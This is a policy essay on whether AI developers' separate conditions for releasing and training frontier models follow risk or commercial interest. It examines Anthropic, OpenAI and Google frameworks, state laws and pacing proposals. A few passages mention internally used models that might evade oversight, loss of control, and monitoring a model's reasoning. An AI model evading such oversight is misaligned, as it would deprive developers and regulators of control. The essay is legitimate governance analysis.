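Even if release and training carry different dangers, developers may have drawn the line between them where it suits their business. On this view, they accept conditions they can meet while still selling and building, and avoid or rewrite conditions that would make them stop. No single critic makes the whole argument. Tech Trenches comes closest, and other parts come from Zvi Mowshowitz and critics of Anthropic's 2026 revision.

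### Safeguards can satisfy a release condition

A developer whose model fails a release condition can often add filters, vet its customers or block a few subjects, and then start selling. A training condition may require protection that takes years to build, while rivals keep improving their models. If so, a company that wants to keep up with them will accept strict conditions on release but resist them on training.

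Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from a defender of Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of its policy. He believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without a policy that required it. Staff had to build classifiers into the products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partners who sell the models to run the same filters. Anthropic kept selling its models while staff did this hard work.

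Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to achieve security against state hackers in time were to pause development, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either unilaterally.

The reply is that withholding a model costs money too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. If a general release of Mythos would have raised sales by a tenth, withholding it for four of those months cost roughly $1.1 billion in sales. The tenth is a guess, but Anthropic would have lost sales at any plausible figure, and some customers who went to a rival would have stayed there.

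A training delay can also set a developer back by less than its full length. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research will make up for some, but by no means all, of the six weeks.

Companies can meet training conditions, as well as release conditions, by adding safeguards. OpenAI ended its training pauses in 2026 after a few weeks of engineering, while in November Anthropic was still holding new models back from general release because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. How burdensome a condition is depends on how long the missing safeguard takes to build. The critics are right that the one safeguard likely to take years, security against state attackers, belonged mainly to the training condition.

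### Higher thresholds and conditions that depend on rivals

OpenAI restricts release at its High threshold but halts development only at Critical. Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. It had earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed that pledge, arguing that at least one rival never would.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share prospectus in much the same way. He concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. That was a little too pessimistic, because Anthropic had disclosed in the same prospectus that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month, and it later added the 14-day waiting period unilaterally.

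If the danger comes from customers, a rule based on risk would also set a higher threshold for halting training than for restricting release. OpenAI's biological thresholds are therefore consistent with both the commercial explanation and the risk-based one.

Dangers that arise inside the company are a better test, because for those a risk-based rule should be at least as strict about training and internal use as about release. OpenAI does poorly on this test, since its only specific requirement at the High level for self-improvement is security, and it moved autonomous replication out of the categories that can trigger a halt. Google does better on internal use. It requires a safety case before staff do high-risk work with a model that can automate AI research, but not before further training.

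Anthropic's collective-action argument is also a reason to make a condition depend on rivals, since stopping alone may not make anyone safer. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic often cannot find out what safeguards its competitors use, so a promise to pause whenever it lacked that information could commit it to a very damaging delay that nobody thought useful. He concedes that the promises Anthropic did make about competitors mostly signal its intentions, and he expects little good or harm from them.

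This part of the critics' case is stronger evidence about restraint in general than about the separation. Anthropic's promises to delay cover both training and release, and OpenAI and Google can both take rivals into account when they decide on a release. A company that used competition to justify training, but kept its limits on release whatever its rivals did, would fit the commercial explanation much better.

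### Conditions loosened as models approached them

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the history of Anthropic's policy with the company's value. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion in September 2023, when it promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and far more in February 2026, when it dropped the promise. The comparison doesn't establish why Anthropic dropped it, because over the same period the models became more capable and the policy's requirements became harder to meet.

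The timing of particular changes is stronger evidence. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard in the same month that it first had to meet the standard. Williams and Freund show that the loosening had begun earlier. In its original policy, Anthropic allowed itself to relax its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, replaced this with the broader exception for careless rivals that Anthropic kept until version 3.0.

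Google dropped its option to pause development, and OpenAI stopped tying its tests to growth in computing power. Both changes weakened the checks on training. Release conditions also loosened, for example when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but training conditions loosened more.

The developers reply that they gave reasons, and that in Anthropic's case the change was not sudden. Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, a year before it took effect and three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. But he says he thought it urgent because Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within about two years, and the company could not meet the requirements by then without something like a pause. The critics say Anthropic changed the rule because keeping it would have been too expensive. Karnofsky largely agrees, and argues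 that the expense would have improved safety too little.

Williams and Freund found no stated reason for Anthropic's removal of radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy, and could only suppose that Anthropic now thought them unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic also dropped its promise to write a case on misaligned models at AI R&D-4, a threshold its models were close to in February. It now only recommends that the industry make a strong argument of this kind, at a higher threshold, though Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. Anthropic would not have lost its lead by writing a document, so competition is a weak reason for dropping this duty.

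### Sales that pay for the next model

A developer that withholds its products loses the income that pays for its research. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company warned investors that slower-than-expected growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

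Anthropic's fixed costs are very large. Under one set of agreements, it expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times. That is about $37 billion a year, nearly half of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October, which MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* puts at $81 billion.

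The money also funds the research that the frameworks treat as most dangerous. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says that Anthropic is asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

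However, Anthropic does not depend on next month's sales. Mowshowitz calculates that before its share offering it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of that, and that the offering brought in about $81 billion more. It could probably train its next model without releasing another one first. It could not keep doing this for many years, since he estimates its computing commitments total roughly $800 billion.

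The fixed costs also complicate the critics' argument. A company that halts training still has to pay for its chips, but it can use at least some of them to serve customers. If it withdraws its products, it has the same bills but loses the income from those products. Withdrawing existing models would therefore probably hurt a developer more in the short run than halting training. Consistent with this, the developers delayed new models and paused training in 2026 but, as far as their announcements show, kept selling the models they had already released.

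Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A company that wants to show investors a profit could therefore have a financial reason to slow training, and a pause would be weak evidence of its concern for safety.

A mixed motive doesn't make a rule wrong or show that the people who wrote it are insincere. Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is mostly honest, though some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy before the share offering. Alberto's reasons are that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about, and that someone who must satisfy investors can care about other things too.

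Amodei himself relies on other companies' commercial motives to spread safety practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, though he worries that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic.

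If a filter stops an attack, it makes no difference why the company installed it. Motive matters more where a framework leaves a decision to the company, such as whether a model has become Critical or whether security is adequate. Outsiders then have to trust people who stand to lose from a strict answer. The training conditions rely heavily on such judgement. OpenAI writes its own Critical standard, and Google does not name who decides on further training.

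### The dispute over version 3

The sharpest argument about motive concerns Anthropic's February 2026 revision. Karnofsky was in an unusual position to defend the revision. He had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, written the Carnegie paper on if-then commitments, and worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025.

Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for these policies. He wanted to push companies to build safeguards and to test practices that governments could later require. He wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would pause unilaterally.

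He judges a safety measure by how much risk it removes relative to how much it hurts the business. He argues that companies respond best to ambitious but achievable goals, and that resistance to jailbreaks was such a goal but the security expected at ASL-4 was not. He thinks the security goal distorted Anthropic's work, because staff who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would have brought unreasonable demands on the company. He also expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, it would look over-alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a pause might still be right one day, but he does not trust himself to define the circumstances in advance.

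Karnofsky's critics answered that this was not what Anthropic had led them to believe. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding, and said they had told him to hold the company to it. Others had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause, which some people had relied on in choosing their careers. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

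The critics also questioned whether a promise means much if the company can rewrite it. Karnofsky replied that the revision had taken a year of hard work, so Anthropic could hardly change its policy on a whim. But a slow revision process doesn't show that the policy would hold once Anthropic's leaders had decided that a pause was a bad idea.

Another critic objected to the way Anthropic divides developers into careful and careless ones. The critic argued that a company is careful because of what it does, and that if it moves as fast as a careless rival to keep up, it is no longer careful. Someone else complained that the discussion had largely ignored how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from a share offering.

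Both sides can find support in the early documents. METR's 2023 proposal let a developer continue if rivals posed an unacceptable risk, which fits Karnofsky's account of what he intended. But Anthropic's first policy limited its exception to an extreme emergency, so readers had good reason to think its promise to pause was firmer than the one METR had outlined.

Williams and Freund take a position between the two sides. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused when it had to, though they had never thought a pause likely and accept that it would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which Anthropic chose and they prefer, was to drop the promise and explain why.

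They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the danger unacceptable and goes ahead anyway would not provoke the same reaction. They also list promises that Anthropic could easily have made without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

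That list is a useful test of the collective-action argument, because fear of careless rivals explains why a company would refuse to stop for years but not why it would refuse a promise that put it at almost no disadvantage. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic seemed to push for stronger regulation less than its own reasoning implied it should, since regulation would remove the disadvantage of acting alone. Amodei's proposals in November partly addressed this second complaint.

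Version 3.0 ended the separate conditions, so it is better evidence about Anthropic's attitude to halts than about the separation itself. But the changes did not affect release and training equally. Anthropic kept its existing protections against misuse and mainly gave up a future requirement for state-level security, which would have limited its training.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay. Tech Trenches, writing when the gain was still about 7 per cent, took the rise as a sign that investors did not see a six-week delay as a cost. If investors expected no cost, the delay would be poor evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices.

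The rise in the share price is weak evidence for this, because too much else happened on the same day. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. MarketBeat also lists an analyst's estimate that annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December. Investors were also expecting a cybersecurity announcement, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

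Technology shares in general were rising too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45 per cent. Anthropic outperformed it by more than 14 percentage points, but its shares had been climbing before the essay appeared. Early figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) show the Nasdaq rising 2.31 per cent on the previous trading day, so Anthropic had beaten it by almost nine points with no such announcement. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* describes a longer recovery, from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a record $122.18 on 3 December.

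Investors also knew about part of the delay before 30 November, because Anthropic had disclosed it in the October prospectus. The price that day could respond only to what was new, such as the January date and the pause in general release. MarketWatch quotes an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush who expected no "material impacts" on revenue unless the delays grew longer and thought the market had already allowed for short ones.

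A share price also reflects only part of the harm a delay could do to Anthropic, because investors care about profit. Anthropic could lose its technical lead without losing much profit, or the delay could reassure large customers enough to make up for the loss. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* mentions the second possibility. The rise in the share price gives a little support to the view that a six-week delay did Anthropic little harm, but it is almost no evidence of how Anthropic would treat a delay of a year.

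### What each reading predicts

The two readings overlap a good deal, but they lead to different expectations on three points.

| | If the separation follows the risks | If it serves commercial interest | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do thresholds sit? | Higher for training when the danger comes from customers, but not when it arises inside the company | Higher for training whatever the danger | Higher for training in biology; mixed for dangers inside the company |
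| Which condition gives way first? | Whichever turns out to fit the danger badly | The training condition | Mostly the training condition |
| What happens when a halt is expensive? | The halt lasts until the safeguards are ready | The company shortens the halt, narrows it or rewrites the rule | Partial halts lasting weeks; Anthropic removed the rule that might have required years |

The position of the thresholds is the weakest evidence on whether the separation is a commercial convenience. Either reading would predict OpenAI's approach to biological weapons. On dangers inside the company, OpenAI's rules for self-improvement fit the commercial reading, while Google's rule on internal use fits the other reading, though that rule will not burden Google until a model can automate a whole research team.

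The order in which developers relaxed their conditions favours the critics. If developers had only been correcting mistakes, some revisions should have made the training condition much stricter. A few did, as when Google raised its recommended security for misuse and OpenAI added monitoring and evidence of alignment during training after the July incident. But the larger changes to the published frameworks mostly loosened that condition, and a developer can withdraw a practice described in a blog post more easily than a formal condition.

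The events of 2026 rule out the crudest version of the commercial argument, that a developer never gives up anything that matters. OpenAI stopped important parts of its training for a total of 25 days, and Anthropic delayed a generation of models when its policy did not require it to. Mowshowitz, who is critical of Anthropic's standards, grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it does not.

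A milder commercial explanation remains plausible, in which developers accept delays of weeks but not falling behind their competitors. The collective-action argument also remains plausible, since a company that sincerely fears its rivals' carelessness would behave in nearly the same way. The difference is that a sincere company would be more likely to make promises that require little of it, and to accept long delays that don't threaten its position. Anthropic has not made such promises, which counts against it, but it has delayed when nothing forced it to, which counts in its favour.

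If in January Anthropic extends its delay by several months while its rivals keep training, the commercial reading will be hard to maintain. Outsiders will learn much less if it starts on schedule, because Anthropic decides for itself what is good enough. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects that he would notice in time, or that he would then stop.

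## How rules written for the whole industry treat the two decisions

Company frameworks are weak evidence on whether release and training need separate conditions, because the companies that write them profit from both. Governments and nonprofits have no model to sell, and a rule that binds every developer removes the fear that one careful company will fall behind. Their rules and proposals mostly keep the two decisions separate, which suggests that the separation is more than a convenience for companies. But the state laws regulate release more closely than training, while several independent proposals put the stricter condition on training.

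### Commitments, codes and laws

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. Companies can sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, to help show they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. METR's template for smaller developers has no legal force unless a company or a government adopts it.

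| Text | Release | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Only if the remaining risk stays below the company's own thresholds | No separate condition | Same condition as release |
| EU Code | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Apparently the same condition | Same condition |
| SB 53 | The company must publish how it decides | The company must publish how it manages the risk | No condition |
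| RAISE Act, final form | Much as in California | Much as in California | No condition |
| METR's template | Adequate security, and safeguards against misuse | A safety case for models that automate AI research | Adequate security, and a safety case that a third party approves |

At Seoul, the companies promised to assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model. A strict reading would require a company whose filters kept failing to stop both training and releasing the model, while a lenient reading would let it continue training as long as the risk from training alone stayed below its threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed, and the rules they later wrote for continuing to train a withheld model depend on the lenient reading.

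The EU chapter comes closer to making training conditional on risk. A company that signs it may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it judges the large-scale risks acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before proceeding. However, the specific steps are to keep the model off the market or withdraw it, add safeguards, and assess the risk again, and none of them is to stop a training run. The AI Act also lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model, but gives it no equally explicit power to halt training.

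California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not forbid them to release, use or train a dangerous model. The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and how it deals with internally used models that might evade oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. The law addresses training mainly by requiring the company to describe how it protects unreleased weights.

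New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and largely follows California's law. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes both states' laws as transparency laws, which Anthropic supported when nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* found no specific legal constraints on what companies could do with systems built through automated research. It argued against adding such constraints yet, because policymakers probably could not design them well.

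The duty to follow a published framework could have made a company's promise to halt training legally binding, but OpenAI left its promise out of its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and use another for its real decisions. A regulator might argue that both documents count, but a company still has good reason to leave its firmest promises about training out of the one the state can most easily enforce.

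### METR's halting rules

METR separates release from training, but its training condition is much stricter than the companies' conditions. Before developing a model that can automate AI research, a company must be able to protect the weights from the top-priority operations of state hackers. According to the RAND report that Anthropic cited in February, nobody can currently do this. A company that adopted METR's template might have to wait years before developing such a model.

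Under the section on halting, a company may not release a model until it has confirmed that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it cannot confirm this within four weeks of starting its capability tests, it must also halt frontier development. The four weeks presumably give staff time to finish the assessment, but they are hard to justify if the company already knows its security is poor, since someone could steal the weights during that time.

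Under METR's rules, a company must do the same study of cyberattack risk before training a more capable model or releasing its current one widely. It must examine whether the current model could cause catastrophic harm out of proportion to its value for defence. METR leaves the safeguards that would follow from the study to be worked out. It also cautions that its measures for frontier models may be inadequate for the companies that lead the field.

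### Restricting training while leaving products alone

Other outsiders also want to separate the decisions, and most would be stricter about training. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress think tank, want rules to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing development outweigh the drawbacks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when companies develop AI above a given capability level, not by when they sell it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do today.

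Such a rule is easiest to write for security. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing American companies' weights. He suggests that Congress could require companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. Such a law would restore the kind of training condition that Anthropic dropped in February.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) takes the opposite position, that companies should keep developing but face stronger checks before a broad release. The article compares AI companies to drug makers, which experiment freely in the laboratory but must prove a drug safe before selling it. The comparison works for misuse by customers but fits poorly with dangers inside the company, because an unreleased model, unlike an untested drug, could break into another firm's computers or help design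 the next model.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would restrict development much more heavily. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Amodei's five principles

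Amodei's June 2026 proposal was mainly about release. Qualified third parties would test models above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block or reverse their deployment if the risks were unacceptable. He compared this with the regulation of aircraft. Companies would also have to protect their model weights, but the proposal did not give the government power to block training.

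Amodei's November proposals, which apply only to frontier companies, also cover training and internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in some detail.

| Principle | What companies or regulators would do | What it adds to the three company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release | A fixed checkpoint at the start of training |
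| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed third party tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control | An outside authority that can block release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision | A way to check decisions while the company is making them |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance later ones, except for safety work | A limit on internal use that applies even if the model passes its tests |
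| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks training or deployment if safety has not kept up | Thresholds that the company does not set for itself |

The biggest change is in who decides. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could overrule a company's own judgement before a model had any customers.

Outside approval depends on reliable tests. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because scientists cannot reliably determine what a model might do in future. The problem is worse for training than for release, because a regulator reviewing a planned training run has no finished model to test and must rely on forecasts.

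The waiting period avoids much of this problem, because a company has to wait whether or not anyone finds a fault. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations of models a year and a 90-day wait at most four, compared with 26 under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, the voluntary rule would add at most 12 weeks of waiting, and the proposed law would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

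Someone would still have to decide when a model is "much more capable", and a company could try to stay below that threshold by improving its models in small steps. The wait also doesn't limit how much better each generation is. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Wiblin thinks a federal AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 votes in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, so they would need 11 senators and as many as 40 representatives from outside their party. Wiblin expects it to be difficult to win those votes without weakening the rules until they are of little use.

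### OpenAI's shared capability limits

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki proposes a common limit on development, a capability level that developers would agree not to pass until they have achieved a concrete improvement in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such an improvement is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He also wants companies to have shared ways of testing the safety cases for such models by the time anyone first uses them, which would cover internal use.

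Pachocki would base the limit partly on log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that came next. OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be around 50 per cent, but does not know what they will be.

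Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI halts development after it finds that a model has a particular Critical ability. A limit on general capability, which the framework lacks, could stop training before anyone had identified the danger. It would also be the same for every company, whereas the companies at Seoul each chose their own thresholds.

OpenAI's own figures illustrate how much perplexity misses. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although almost three years separate them. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have permitted nearly all of the progress OpenAI made through reinforcement learning and reasoning. Pachocki does not say how he would combine perplexity with other measurements.

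OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted by Altman and Brockman on 30 November, calls for safeguards at each threshold and also for a limit on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned. The company frameworks generally allow training to continue if the safeguards are good enough. Under this principle, training might have to stop even with such safeguards, at least until people's abilities or their confidence in the safeguards had grown.

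Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Pachocki did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until OpenAI supplies these details, the halt in its own framework remains the firmer commitment.

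### Whether such rules favour incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would let established companies shut out newcomers by writing rules that only firms with many lawyers can meet. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports this objection and his complaint that Amodei does not say how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

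Incumbents may also obtain a weak rule that displaces stronger ones. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, recall that technology companies resisted regulation of facial recognition before beginning to support it in 2019. Washington State then passed a Microsoft-backed law that relied on measures such as optional audits, although many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology.

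Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI sees a similar pattern in a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in the autumn. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the company had shared a first translation of its ideas with a few congressional offices and would revise the part on state laws (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should primarily set a minimum that states can exceed. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be better evidence than the draft or the essay.

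The reply to the concern about newcomers is that the law would exempt smaller companies. It would apply to a newcomer only once that company could build a model near the frontier, and a company that can pay for such a training run can probably pay for an audit.

How much a rule favours incumbents also depends on which decision it restricts. Suppose a regulator blocks new releases by an established company and a newcomer for six months. The established company still earns money from its older models, and its staff can use the blocked model to build the next one, while the newcomer may have nothing to sell. A rule that also restricts internal use and training removes part of this advantage, which gives anyone worried about incumbents a reason to prefer it.

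The waiting period could put the leading company at a disadvantage. The top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so 60 to 90 days is a large part of any lead. If the law applied only to models that advanced the whole industry's frontier, a company catching up would not have to wait. If it instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, every company would have to wait, and the leader would be more likely to stay ahead.

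Under OpenAI's limits, companies below a limit could catch up while those at the limit waited, but the company with the most money for safety research would probably be the first to meet the conditions for passing it. Requiring that company to share its monitoring methods would let others follow sooner.

A voluntary agreement on such limits also risks breaking competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers AI companies advice on reducing this risk. A law that set the limits would avoid much of the problem, since each company would be following a public rule instead of a private agreement with its competitors.
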